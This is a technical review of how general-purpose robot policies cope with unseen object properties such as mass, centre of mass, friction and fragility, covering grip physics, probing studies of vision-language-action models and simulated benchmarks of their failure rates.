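# Physical safety of general-purpose robot policies handling objects with unknown properties

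## Which properties of an object can a robot not see, and how can they cause harm?

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on data from many robots, tasks and objects, that people can instruct in ordinary language to do new tasks. Older robots used separate modules for perception, planning and control, each engineered for a narrow job. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (Physical AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes a shift from these modules to single models that turn an instruction such as "unload the truck" directly into movement commands. Nobody can list in advance every object that a robot running such a model will pick up. Whether a pick-up goes well depends largely on the object's weight, weight distribution, slipperiness and fragility, which a camera image does not show.

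### From an image to a motion

A policy is the function that maps what a robot senses to its next actions. In a robot foundation model, the policy is the trained network, and it usually takes one of two forms. One is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and a written instruction directly to robot actions. Developers typically start from a model pretrained on web images and text and train it further on recorded robot tasks, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026). *Gemini Robotics* (2025) presents a VLA that Google DeepMind built on its general-purpose model Gemini 2.0.

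The other form is the world action model (WAM), which predicts how the scene will change and produces the actions that bring this about. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) express the difference as two functions in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*. A VLA computes actions = f(*o*, *ℓ*), while a WAM computes (future observations, actions) = f(*o*, *ℓ*), where *o* is the robot's observations so far and *ℓ* is the instruction. Some WAMs generate the observations and actions together, while others predict the future images first and then work out which actions would lead to them.

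Most policies for handling objects issue an action chunk, a short sequence of commands that the robot carries out before the policy processes new camera images. The commands are usually target positions for the gripper or for each joint. A low-level controller, a fast conventional program, drives the motors toward each target. It measures the remaining gap using proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own joint positions, speeds and, on some robots, torques. According to Kadam and Parsa, the policy's network often runs at a few hertz, while the robot receives commands at tens to hundreds of hertz. A chunk of 50 commands at 50 Hz lasts one second. An object that slips out of the gripper at table height reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so it can land before the policy processes another image.

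Weight matters at the last step of this path, in the low-level controller. Engineers build the arm's own weight into this controller, but they cannot build in the weight of an object that nobody has weighed, so an unexpected load tends to make the arm sag or lag behind its targets. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated example in which a policy carries a box of cream cheese to a basket. It succeeds without any extra load. With a hidden downward force of 35 newtons, about the weight of 3.6 kg, the policy sends the same commands and the box does not reach the basket.

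### The hidden properties

A hidden property is a physical property that affects the outcome of an action but cannot be read reliably from an image by a robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length review from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, classes colour, texture and shape as directly observable, but not mass, friction, stiffness, compliance or fragility. Centre of mass and the contents of a closed container are also hidden properties.

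Mass affects every stage of handling. A heavier object needs a firmer grasp, rises later and less than planned, takes more force to push, and can arrive low or tilted. A camera can miss even a large difference in mass. In Xu's (2026) *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, filling a simulated milk carton raised its mass from 31.7 g to 308.9 g without changing a pixel in the image. People adjust once they feel the difference. Studies of human grasping that Xu cites found that people lift heavier objects later and more slowly.

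The centre of mass is the point at which an object's weight effectively acts. If it lies to one side of the fingers, the object twists in the grasp as soon as it leaves the table. The centre of mass also affects how an object moves when pushed. In the *ArtReg* (2025) experiments, researchers put a 500 g metal cylinder inside objects that weighed 200 to 400 g. The loaded and unloaded versions looked identical, but a loaded one turned when the robot pushed in line with its geometric centre. An object whose centre of mass lies near the edge of its base can stand while the gripper steadies it and fall over when released.

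Friction depends on both surfaces in contact, not on the object alone. *ViTacPhys* (2026), a dataset of human grasps, measured it by placing each object on a plane coated with the same silicone as the touch sensors and tilting the plane until the object slid. The friction coefficient is the tangent of that angle, so a coefficient of 0.5 corresponds to about 27 degrees and 0.2 to about 11. The coefficient changes if the fingertips are made of a different material or if a dry bottle gets wet. Friction at the fingers helps determine whether a grasp holds, and friction under an object helps determine whether it slides or tips when pushed. For example, suppose a robot pushes a box at a point 12 cm above the table, and the box's centre of mass is 4 cm in from the bottom edge it would tip over. The box slides if its coefficient of friction with the table is below 4/12, or about 0.33, and tips if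 it is above.

Stiffness is the force needed to squeeze an object by a given distance, and fragility is how readily that force breaks it. A drinking glass is stiff and fragile, while a steel block is stiff but not fragile. Stiffness matters most when a gripper closes to a set position. If the fingers close 2 mm too far on an object with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre, they add 2 newtons of force. On an object twenty times as stiff, they add up to 40 newtons, or less if the fingers flex. The same calculation applies when an arm sets an object down on a table that is 2 mm higher than expected.

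An object's contents can change its other properties during a task. Liquid runs to the low side of a tilted container and shifts the centre of mass, and loose parts in a box do the same more abruptly. Liquid can also spill from an open container. Under a steady sideways acceleration *a*, its surface tilts by an angle whose tangent is *a*/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 2 m/s², the tilt is about 11.5 degrees, which raises the liquid by 8 mm at the wall of a mug with a 4 cm radius. Sloshing at the start and end of a movement raises it further.

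These differences are ordinary. In *RoboTwin-Phys*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out that mass changes with loading, friction with wear, and the centre of mass with manufacturing tolerances and contents. When they varied such conditions in simulation, along with table geometry and camera position, the success rates of five policies fell from 77–93% to 32–44%.

### What looks suggest and what contact reveals

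An image gives some information about these properties. A ceramic surface suggests that an object is fragile, a wet sheen suggests low friction, and the object's type and size suggest a typical weight. According to the survey *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025), models that estimate mass from images combine cues like these, and they are usually more reliable in a narrow domain such as food than in open settings. The cues fail when an object isn't typical of its type. For example, a full carton can look the same as an empty one but weigh much more.

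A method that works from images alone has to make assumptions about the properties it cannot see. *Learning to Predict Contact Force Distributions from Vision Leveraging Object Geometry Priors* (2026) explicitly assumes that density is uniform, friction is fixed, and containers are full. Its predictions may get worse when an object's centre of mass is far from the middle or the friction differs from the assumed value. The paper suggests touch, force sensing and context as possible ways to determine what vision cannot.

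A robot can measure many of the properties it cannot see by touching the object. The force during a lift indicates mass, deformation under a light squeeze indicates stiffness, and movement under a controlled push helps narrow down friction. In *Before the Tipping Point*, Hyland, Xiao and Onal (2026) had a robot arm with a force sensor push unknown objects until they began to tip, then draw back. From one such push, they estimated the object's mass, the height of its centre of mass and the angle at which it would topple, each with an error of about 5% or less.

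Two difficulties remain even with good sensors. The first is that a robot cannot easily learn how fragile an object is by handling it, because the direct way to find the breaking point is to break the object. The robot has to estimate that limit from appearance or a label, or use a cautious default. The second is that a robot gets evidence from a lift only once it already holds the load. This may matter little for an arm bolted to a bench, but the balancing wheeled humanoid in *Heavy lifting tasks via haptic teleoperation of a wheeled humanoid* (2025) needed an estimate of the object's mass before the grasp, because it had to change its lean as soon as it took the weight.

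### How much a two-finger grip can hold

The simplest grasp shows how these properties combine. Two flat fingers press on an object from opposite sides, each with grip force *F*. Friction at each finger can support at most *μF*, where *μ* is the friction coefficient. Together the fingers must carry the object's weight and also the force needed to accelerate it, so the grip holds if

2*μF* ≥ *m*(g + *a*),

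where *m* is the mass and *a* the upward acceleration. Paul, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysVGGT*, use the version without acceleration, *F* = *m*g/(2*μ*), to choose a grip force from a photograph. With 10 newtons per finger, the heaviest object that stays in the grip is:

| Friction coefficient | At rest | Accelerating upward at 2 m/s² | Stopping a descent at 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 kg | 0.85 kg | 0.50 kg |
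| 0.2 | 0.41 kg | 0.34 kg | 0.20 kg |

An emergency stop can shake loose an object that the robot was carrying without trouble. Stopping a downward movement means accelerating the object upward, which adds to the load on the grip. An arm that descends at 0.5 m/s and halts in 0.05 seconds decelerates at 10 m/s².

The limit is proportional to the friction coefficient, so small errors in the coefficient matter. Paul and colleagues report an average error of 0.10 on real objects, the best result in their comparison. If a robot assumes a coefficient of 0.5 and the true value is 0.4, the limit at rest drops from 1.02 kg to 0.82 kg.

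Squeezing harder can keep a slippery object from falling, but it can also break the object. To hold 1.02 kg between two fingers at a friction coefficient of 0.2, each finger must press with 25 newtons, compared with 10 newtons at a coefficient of 0.5. If the object cracks at 20 newtons, any grip strong enough to hold it will crack it, and the robot must carry it another way, such as by supporting it from below. A robot that knows only the object's mass cannot determine whether a safe grip force exists.

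The inequality also leaves out rotation. If each finger has a round pad of 1 cm radius with evenly spread pressure, then at 10 newtons per finger and a friction coefficient of 0.5, the two pads together resist a twist of at most about 0.067 newton-metres. A 0.5 kg object exceeds that once its centre of mass is more than about 1.4 cm to the side of the fingers. In practice the distance is shorter, because holding the weight uses part of the friction. The object can therefore swing down in the grip even though it is less than half as heavy as the table allows at rest. *Foundation Model-Driven Grasping of Unknown Objects via Center of Gravity Estimation* (2025) identifies uneven mass distribution as a cause of drops and imbalance for this reason.

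### The hazards

A wrong value for one or more of these properties can cause seven physical hazards: dropping, crushing, tipping, spilling, overrunning a stop, overloading a joint and, in robots that have to balance, falling over.

| Hidden property | What looks can suggest | What contact adds | Main hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Typical weight for the type and size | Force during the lift | Dropping, overrunning a stop, overloading a joint, loss of balance |
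| Centre of mass | The middle of the visible shape | Twist at the wrist, turning under a push | Dropping, tipping, overloading a joint, loss of balance |
| Friction | Material, visible wetness | Slip | Dropping, tipping, crushing if the robot squeezes harder to compensate |
| Stiffness | Material | Deformation under a light squeeze | Crushing, dropping |
| Fragility | Material | Little, short of breakage | Crushing, breakage on placement |
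| Contents | An open top or a clear wall | Weight, forces that shift during motion | Spilling, tipping, loss of balance |

The grip calculation covers dropping and crushing. Tipping depends on friction and the height of the centre of mass. An object whose centre of mass is 4 cm in from the edge of its base and 5 cm up can lean about 39 degrees before it topples. If the centre of mass is 10 cm up, the object can lean only about 22 degrees. Two opaque bottles with the same outline can differ this much if one is nearly empty and the other is full.

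Extra mass also increases the stopping distance, which is *Mv*²/(2*B*) for a moving mass *M* at speed *v* and a braking force *B*. With a braking force of 100 newtons, a 10 kg arm moving at 1 m/s stops in 5 cm, but it needs 7.5 cm if the gripper holds a 5 kg object. A program that starts to brake 6 cm from a person's hand would therefore hit the hand when the arm is carrying the object. At the same speed, the collision also has 50% more energy than it would without the object.

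The torque an object's weight puts on a robot's joint is proportional to the object's mass and its horizontal distance from the joint. A 3 kg object held 0.8 m out from the shoulder loads that joint with about 24 newton-metres, compared with about 9 at 0.3 m. A robot can therefore lift an object safely close to its body and then overload a joint when it extends its arm. An overloaded joint may stall, overheat or trigger a protective shutdown, and any of these can leave the object hanging in an awkward place or cause the robot to drop it.

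Loss of balance is the hazard that leaves a robot the fewest safe responses. A fixed arm can usually stop when something unexpected happens, but a biped that cuts power to its motors falls, along with whatever it is holding. If a 40 kg humanoid holds 7 kg half a metre in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves about 7 cm forward, which is a large share of the length of its foot. The simulated robot in *Adaptive Whole-Body MPC with Optimal Posture Planning for Humanoid Robots* (2026) stayed up while holding an unknown heavy load by lowering its posture, and the controller had to work harder when the robot lifted a 7 kg object. In *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026), researchers put sandbags on the left side of a four-legged robot, which shifts its centre of mass sideways and makes balance harder.

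### Failed tasks, damaged objects and injured people

The Physical AI Safety Institute grades robot failures as inconvenient (the robot freezes), costly (it destroys a fragile object) or harmful (it collides with a person or an animal). The grade depends on the surroundings as much as on the error. A robot that misjudges friction might let a closed milk carton slip back into the basket, which only fails the task. The same error could make it drop a glass and break it on a stone floor, or drop a pan of hot oil beside a child and possibly injure someone.

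Most published experiments count only failed tasks. In LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, an episode succeeds when the objects end up where the goal check requires. The check doesn't record whether an egg in the right bowl is cracked, or whether a heavy jar swung past someone's face on its way to the shelf. Some failures are also harmless, but a robot that doesn't lift a box scores the same as one that throws it. Success rates are therefore useful evidence that a hidden property has disrupted a policy, but weak evidence about damage and even weaker evidence about injury.

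### Why conventional industrial robots largely avoid the problem

Factories have used strong, fast robot arms for decades and have avoided most of these problems by removing the unknowns. An arm on a production line may handle the same part thousands of times a day. Before it starts, an engineer weighs the part and the gripper, or takes the figures from the design files, and enters their mass, centre of mass and resistance to rotation into the controller. The controller uses those values to compute motor torques, limit acceleration to what the joints can withstand, and distinguish the expected load from a collision. The engineer also chooses a gripper to suit the part, sets its force and tests the full cycle at speed, and a fence often keeps people out.

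An industrial robot can't see an object's hidden properties, but a person has measured the ones that matter. Lu and colleagues argue that classical robot software remains effective as long as engineers can specify the task, the dynamics and the surroundings accurately enough. These measurements therefore protect against harm only while the specification is accurate. If a full container arrives where the program expects an empty one, an industrial arm faces the same physical hazards as any other robot.

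Robot foundation models are deliberately designed to work without this arrangement, since their value lies in handling things that nobody has specified. The change extends beyond homes. *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (2026) warns that even in factories, where humanoids carry boxes, the load's properties may be unknown, differ from task to task or change while the robot is carrying it.

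## Do robot policies register how heavy or fragile an object is, and do they act on it?

When nobody has measured an object in advance, a robot can allow for its weight or fragility only if its policy accounts for that property. The network has to encode the property, meaning that its internal state differs systematically between, say, heavy and light objects. A network can encode a property without using it, so this difference must also change the commands it issues. Xu tested seven widely used VLAs for encoding and six of them for use, and concluded that they encode physical properties weakly and do not reliably use them to adapt their motion.

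### Reading a property out of a network

A VLA splits its input into tokens, such as a fragment of a word or a small patch of an image. Each layer of the network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. For each object, Xu averaged the activations of related tokens to get one list for the words that name the object, one for each camera's view, and one for the actions.

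A linear probe is a very simple classifier that a researcher trains on these activations while the VLA itself stays frozen. For a property that comes in degrees, such as mass, the probe compares two objects. If their activations are *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, it computes

*h* = *w* · (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ) + *b*

and predicts that object *i* is the heavier one when *h* is positive. Training sets only the weights *w* and the offset *b*. A guess would be right half the time, so if the probe does better than that on objects left out of its training, the activations carry information about mass. For a property with *K* classes, such as material, the probe computes a score for each class and picks the highest, and chance is 1/*K*.

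Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures whether a property, such as mass, organises the activations as a whole. For every pair of objects, the researcher calculates the distance between their activations and the difference in their mass. The RSA score is the rank correlation between these two sets of numbers. It is 1 if a larger difference in mass always comes with a larger distance, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. RSA can miss a property that a probe finds. For example, if the activations group objects mainly by the room they belong in, with a small consistent shift for mass, a probe can detect the shift while the RSA score for mass stays near 0.

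Xu applied both methods to 200 objects from Open X-Embodiment and 88 from DROID, two large collections of real robot recordings. The language model GPT-4.1 labelled each object for twelve properties by answering questions such as which of two named objects is heavier. Five of the properties were physical: mass, fragility, deformability, friction and size. The other seven were category, material, price, usual location, colour, disposability and whether people associate the object with a sound.

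### What the seven VLAs encode

The probes beat chance for all twelve properties in every stream, and they usually did best on the words that name the object. On those words, they beat chance by 0.19 for both mass and fragility, compared with 0.41 for category and 0.37 for material. Fragility ranked tenth of the twelve properties and mass eleventh.

The gap between mass and category is smaller than it looks, because the mass probe compares pairs and can beat chance by at most 50 percentage points, while the category probe picks among ten classes and can beat it by up to 90. Sound and price are fairer comparisons, since their probes also compare pairs. The probes ranked about 69% of pairs correctly for mass, 80% for price and 81% for sound, so mass is still the weakest signal of the three.

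Robot training weakened the signal in the language stream. Xu compared each VLA with the vision-language model its developers had started from. After robot training, probes on the activations for the object's name did worse on 11 of the 12 properties, and three of the four largest drops were for fragility (0.10), mass (0.08) and deformability (0.07). Probes on the camera stream improved by 0.08 for mass and 0.03 for fragility, but RSA showed no such gain. Location and material organised the activations for the object's name most strongly (0.29 and 0.28), and no physical property scored above 0.21. In the camera and action streams, fragility scored zero or below, even though the probes could still decode it.

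These results depend on GPT-4.1's labels, which matched reference data for about 84% of mass comparisons, 81% for fragility and 79% for deformability. Xu had no reference data for friction. A more basic limitation is that GPT-4.1 judged objects by name, so a carton of milk has the same label whether it is full or empty. The probes therefore test whether a VLA encodes what such objects typically weigh, not what the particular object in the gripper weighs. Larger objects also tend to be heavier, so a probe for mass may partly be detecting size.

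Even a perfect probe would not show that a policy uses the information it encodes. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), researchers trained language models on tasks that either did or didn't require a grammatical property such as tense, and probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases. A probe can also memorise its labels. One probe in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) scored 97.3% at identifying parts of speech but also scored 92.8% when the labels were random. Xu's tests on held-out objects guard against memorisation, but showing that a policy uses the information requires an experiment on its behaviour.

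### What the policies do with a full container

For that experiment, Xu used 23 tasks from LIBERO, where an object's default weight is unrealistically low and a container weighs about as much as an empty one. Xu added the weight of realistic contents and signalled the change to the policy in one of two ways:

- In 13 tasks with sealed containers, such as a milk carton or a wine bottle, only the instruction changed. It named a "full carton of milk", for example. Two control versions kept the default weight and named a "carton of milk" or an "empty carton of milk".
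- In 10 tasks with mugs and bowls, the instruction stayed the same and the image showed coffee or soup inside. These tasks had no control version.

Each policy attempted every task 20 times in each version. All six policies succeeded less often with full containers. When the containers were sealed, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 0.71 to 0.12 and OpenVLA's from 0.81 to 0.49. When the contents were visible, the largest drops were from 0.93 to 0.74 for π0-FAST and from 0.90 to 0.77 for π0.5.

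A success rate doesn't reveal whether a policy adapted, because a policy can succeed with a heavy object either by lifting it differently or by lifting it as usual and getting away with it. Xu therefore compared the commands themselves. From each run, Xu took the ten commands that started when the gripper began to close on the object, and defined the distance *d* between two runs as the root mean square difference between their commands. A measure of direction alone, such as cosine similarity, would miss a lift that is twice as fast along the same path. The ratio *R* then compares runs across versions with runs within a version:

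*R* = *d̄*(original, changed) / ½[*d̄*(original, original) + *d̄*(changed, changed)],

where *d̄* is the average distance over all pairs of runs. Suppose two lifts of the original carton typically differ by 4 mm per command, and so do two lifts of the full one. If a lift of the original carton also differs from a lift of the full one by 4 mm, *R* is 1, and the change has made no more difference than repeating the same task. If they differ by 6 mm, *R* is 1.5.

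For vertical motion, where the extra weight acts, the results were:

| Policy | Reworded, default weight | "Empty", default weight | "Full", heavier | Visible contents, heavier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| π0.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| π0-FAST | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.33 |
| SmolVLA | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 0.98 |
| VLA-JEPA | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| OpenVLA | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

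Most values are close to 1. Three policies are exceptions, but none of them slowed down more for heavier containers. SmolVLA lifted more slowly when the instruction called the container "full", but it slowed down about as much for "empty" (by 9.2 and 9.3 mm per command), so it was responding to the unfamiliar wording. π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA changed their lift when they could see the contents, but they lifted the heavier container faster in all ten tasks, whereas people lift heavier objects more slowly.

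### How well the experiment supports the conclusion

Most of the lost success with sealed containers came from the wording. Adding the weight lowered success by at most 0.08 compared with the "empty" version, so at least 0.51 of SmolVLA's drop of 0.59 had nothing to do with mass. This sensitivity to wording is common. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that seven VLAs lost 22 to 52 percentage points on LIBERO-Para, a benchmark of reworded instructions, mostly because of changed object names. In *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026) found that a new word can disturb the motion even when the policy has understood it. They gave GR00T N1.7 an instruction that used "wooden cabinet" to specify which bowl to take, then replaced the phrase with synonyms such as "sideboard". With the synonyms, the policy still approached the right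 bowl in 223 of 250 runs but completed the task in only 169. With the original wording, it completed the task in all 50 runs.

The fall in success with sealed containers is therefore weak evidence about weight. The comparison of commands is more reliable, because its two controls separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the word "full". The tests with mugs and bowls had no version that showed coffee without adding weight, so it is unclear how much of the lost success came from the load and how much from the changed picture.

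*R* is also insensitive to small changes in the lift, so a value near 1 rules out only large ones. If a command varies from run to run with a standard deviation *σ*, and the cue shifts it by *δ*, *R* is roughly √(1 + *δ*²/2*σ*²). A shift of half a standard deviation therefore raises *R* only to about 1.06.

For π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA, the result concerns only whether the policy anticipates the weight. These policies issue commands in chunks of 50, and Xu kept only the runs in which all ten commands belonged to the chunk already under way at the grasp, so the policy had chosen them before the arm took the weight. The result doesn't show whether the policy would have corrected itself in the next chunk. Xu describes no such restriction for π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA, so their faster lifts could in principle be a reaction to an arm that lagged under the load. The sealed containers are evidence against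 this, since their added weight left both policies at an *R* of 1.01 to 1.03.

Perhaps the strongest objection is that the policies may have had little reason to adapt. *When Robots Outweigh Objects* (Park, Bronars and Agrawal, 2026) examined public simulated demonstrations and found that the arms had an average effective mass (the resistance an arm offers when something pushes on it) of 6 to 16 kg at the point of contact, while the objects weighed 8 to 250 g. The 277 g of milk that Xu added to a carton is less than 5% of even the lowest effective mass, so the usual lift may have been adequate. In *RoboAda*, the hidden load that made a policy fail was about 13 times the weight of that milk. That policy didn't change its commands either, although it had no cue in advance. Xu's result shows that VLAs don't plan a noticeably different lift when told or shown that a container is full, but it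 doesn't show how much this matters at such small weights.

The experiment also covers only one property and was run only in simulation. *PhyDEX* (2026) includes trials on a real arm with cubes that look identical but differ in weight, balance and friction.

### Fragile objects get the same grip

Park, In and colleagues (2026) provide a comparable test for fragility in *ManiPhysicsBench*. They recorded where and how hard the gripper pressed on each object in simulated tasks. After each run, a physics solver calculated the force at which that grasp would crack the object, deform it permanently or dent its wall. A run counted as a safe success only if the policy completed the task and stayed below this limit. The limits are estimates, but the eggshell model's predictions were within 8 to 21% of the breaking loads measured in separate laboratory tests.

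The public VLAs tested on the benchmark had much lower rates of safe success than of ordinary success. Their gripper commands clustered near fully open and fully closed, with similar patterns for different objects. The benchmark includes only objects whose appearance gives some clue to how firmly one can hold them, such as an egg, so a lack of visual information can't explain these results. GPT-4.1 could rank objects by fragility fairly well from their names alone.

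The training labels are part of the reason. Developers often reduce the gripper's position in each recording to "open" or "close", so a policy trained on these labels never sees an example of a gentle grip. When Park and colleagues retrained a VLA with graded labels that depended on the object, its grip varied more between objects and its rate of safe success rose. But its ordinary success rate fell, and the gentler handling carried over only partly to other conditions.

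### The same gap in following instructions

Policies also encode information other than mass and fragility and then fail to use it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a familiar scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object in it. Linear probes could identify the newly named object from the policies' activations with high accuracy. Yet in simulation, the four policies, two VLAs and two WAMs, went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. On real robots, the two VLAs did so in 81% and 94% of trials.

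In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) labelled 381 runs in which they had changed the instruction or the scene. In 69% of them, π0.5 carried out all or part of a behaviour it had learned in training. But when the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it. The policy was selecting a familiar type of motion and steering it with its cameras, rather than replaying a recorded motion. A VLA could therefore adjust well to a carton's position and still lift it the same way whatever it weighs.

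Chen and colleagues also replaced part of π0.5's internal state during a run with the state it would have had in another task, a kind of test that Xu's study did not include. The arm then ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. An equivalent test for mass would shift the activations along the direction that a probe associates with heavy objects and check whether the lift changes. If the lift changed, the policy would have a connection between mass and motion that ordinary inputs don't trigger.

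### Whether demonstrations are to blame

Xu suggests that the training data may be the cause. Most VLAs learn from demonstrations in which a person operates the robot remotely, and these mainly record whether the task succeeded, not whether the motion suited the object. If one way of lifting works for nearly everything in the data, a policy cannot learn a second way from it. Xu did not test this explanation, but other work from 2026 supports it.

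One problem is that the recordings omit the relevant information. Most remote-control devices register only whether the gripper is open or closed, or how wide it is, so the operator's grip force is lost, as *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (2026) points out. The operator often can't feel the object either. Avdiu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *RUMI*, tested what happens when this changes. People used a handheld device to pack a fragile light bulb and a heavy metal block in simulation. In one condition, the device locked when the simulated gripper touched something and then measured how hard the person squeezed. In the other, people had to judge the grip by eye. The researchers trained a separate policy on each set of about 100 demonstrations:

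| Object and condition | Average force in demonstrations | Average force of the policy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb, with feedback | 5.66 N | 5.42 N | 94% |
| Block, with feedback | 22.82 N | 19.86 N | 97% |
| Bulb, by eye | 18.46 N | not reported | 0% |
| Block, by eye | 15.83 N | 13.67 N | 99% |

The simulated bulb broke at 10 N, and the policy trained on demonstrations made by eye broke it every time. That policy did slightly better than the other one on the block, so a benchmark with only sturdy objects would not have revealed this failure. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to handle objects gently from gentle demonstrations. But the two objects look nothing alike, so the policy only had to associate each appearance with a force.

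Objects that look the same are harder. In one of their training methods, Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction required a different motion, so that the policy could no longer rely on the instruction alone. On a real arm, this raised success with objects in new positions from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40. In simulation, however, an early version of the method reduced success on the original tasks from 94% to 24%, because the added scenes required different motions but looked too similar to the original ones for the policy to tell which motion applied. Demonstrations with full and empty cartons could cause the same problem for a policy that has only camera images to tell them apart.

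A policy that adapts to an object's hidden properties needs evidence from contact as well as varied demonstrations. Kajitsuka, Murooka and Kanehiro (2026), in *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration*, recorded people lifting a bar with a hidden centre of mass, putting it down if it tilted, and grasping it again nearer the balance point. They trained a policy on these corrections and let it update an estimate of the bar's properties from how the bar moved. This improved the success rate, but in simulation the policy still succeeded only about 30% of the time when the centre of mass was in a position the demonstrations had not covered.

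Training by trial and error does not depend on what a demonstrator happened to do. Pan, Coros and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, trained a robot hand in simulation to balance a ball on a plate using touch and joint positions, without a camera. The policy did not receive the ball's mass as an input, but over a five-second run its internal states separated into clusters for balls of 50, 150 and 250 g. This was a small network trained for one task, and the clusters are again evidence that the policy encodes mass, not that it uses mass. Still, they suggest that current VLAs encode mass weakly because of how developers train them and what sensors they give them, and that learned policies in general need not share this weakness.

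## How often do policies fail when an object's physics changes but its appearance does not?

A policy that lifts every carton the same way does no harm as long as that lift works. In two simulated benchmarks from 2026 that vary weight, balance and friction, policies succeeded in 32–44% of runs on everyday two-armed tasks and less than 3% on throwing tasks. These results don't isolate the effect of hidden properties, because both benchmarks also vary things a camera can see.

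### Thirteen conditions at once

For *RoboTwin-Phys* (September 2026), Zhang and colleagues started from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, such as stacking bowls or hanging up a mug. At the start of each run, the simulator draws new values for 13 physical attributes and keeps them fixed until the run ends. They cover these conditions:

| Condition | Range | Visible to a camera? |
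|---|---|---|
| Object mass | 0.125 to 4 times the default | No |
| Centre of mass | Up to 1.5 cm off in each direction | No |
| Friction coefficient | 0.01 to 1.25 | No |
| Bounciness (restitution) | 0 to 0.5 | No |
| Damping in drawers, doors and switches | 0 to 25 | No |
| Damping in the robot's own joints | 0.5 to 3 times the default | No |
| Steady sideways force | Up to 10% of the object's weight | No |
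| Object size | 0.85 to 1.05 times the default | Yes |
| Table height | Up to 8 cm lower | Yes |
| Table tilt | Up to 2 degrees | Slightly |
| Camera | Moved up to 10 cm or turned up to 10 degrees | Yes |

The friction coefficient ranges from 0.01, at which an object slides on a slope of 0.6 degrees, to 1.25, at which it stays put on slopes of up to 51 degrees. Nine tasks have narrower ranges for some attributes. The hammer's centre of mass, for example, moves by at most 2 mm, because a larger shift could put it outside the slender tool.

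Before testing the policies, the researchers ran an expert planner on every scene and discarded those in which it failed, so each remaining run has a solution. Each model then attempted each task 100 times. The average success rates were:

| Model | Type | Nothing varies | Looks and layout vary | Physical conditions vary too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | WAM | 91.9% | 91.8% | 44.2% |
| Motus | WAM | 88.7% | 87.0% | 39.6% |
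| FACT | WAM | 88.4% | 86.6% | 39.1% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 82.7% | 76.8% | 31.6% |
| Galaxea-VLA | VLA | 93.7% | 92.8% | 37.8% |

New looks and layouts lowered the models' scores by at most 6 percentage points. The physical conditions lowered them by a further 45 to 55 points. WAMs' scores fell about as much as VLAs', so predicting how the scene will change did not clearly protect them. The first two columns of results come from other groups' published evaluations, so small differences in set-up may account for part of the gap.

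The larger problem is that the last column mixes hidden changes with visible ones. A table that is 8 cm lower or a camera turned by 10 degrees can make a policy reach for the wrong place, whatever the object weighs. Results for single tasks suggest this happened often. Pressing a bell requires no lifting, so mass and friction should matter little, yet the five models succeeded in only 23–62% of runs. All five did better at shaking a bottle (68–87%), which requires a firm grip and fast movement. Poor aim therefore probably explains a good part of the drop. A test that varied only mass, balance and friction would show how much of the drop those properties cause.

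### Throwing objects that look the same

*PhyDEX* (November 2026) varies fewer hidden properties, but its tasks depend on them more. A simulated arm has to pick up an object and throw it into a container out of reach. The simulator multiplies the object's mass by 0.5 to 2 and its friction by 0.8 to 1.2, and shifts its centre of mass by up to 15 mm in each direction, without changing its appearance. The nine tasks combine three kinds of object (evenly weighted, lopsided, or with contents that shift) with three kinds of target (one fixed container, several, or a moving one).

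An object released at position *p* with velocity *v* lands in a fixed container at position *c* if

*p* + *vτ* + ½**g***τ*² = *c*,

where *τ* is the flight time and **g** is the acceleration due to gravity, as a vector. Mass doesn't appear in this equation, because without air resistance heavy and light objects fly alike. The hidden properties do their damage before the release. A heavy object makes the arm lag behind its planned speed, and a lopsided or slippery one can turn or slide in the fingers. Once the object has left the gripper, the robot cannot correct the error.

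The planner that produced the training demonstrations received each object's true properties, which the policies did not. It could also make repeated attempts, whereas the policies had only one. After a miss, the planner shifted its aim by half the predicted error and repeated the throw until the object landed in the container.

The researchers trained three VLAs separately on each task and gave each model 50 attempts per task. GR00T N1.7, a general-purpose model, succeeded in 0.9% of attempts. DynamicVLA, a small model designed for fast reactions, succeeded in 0.2%. ForceVLA, which also receives readings from a force sensor in the wrist, succeeded in 2.4%. No model exceeded 10% on any task.

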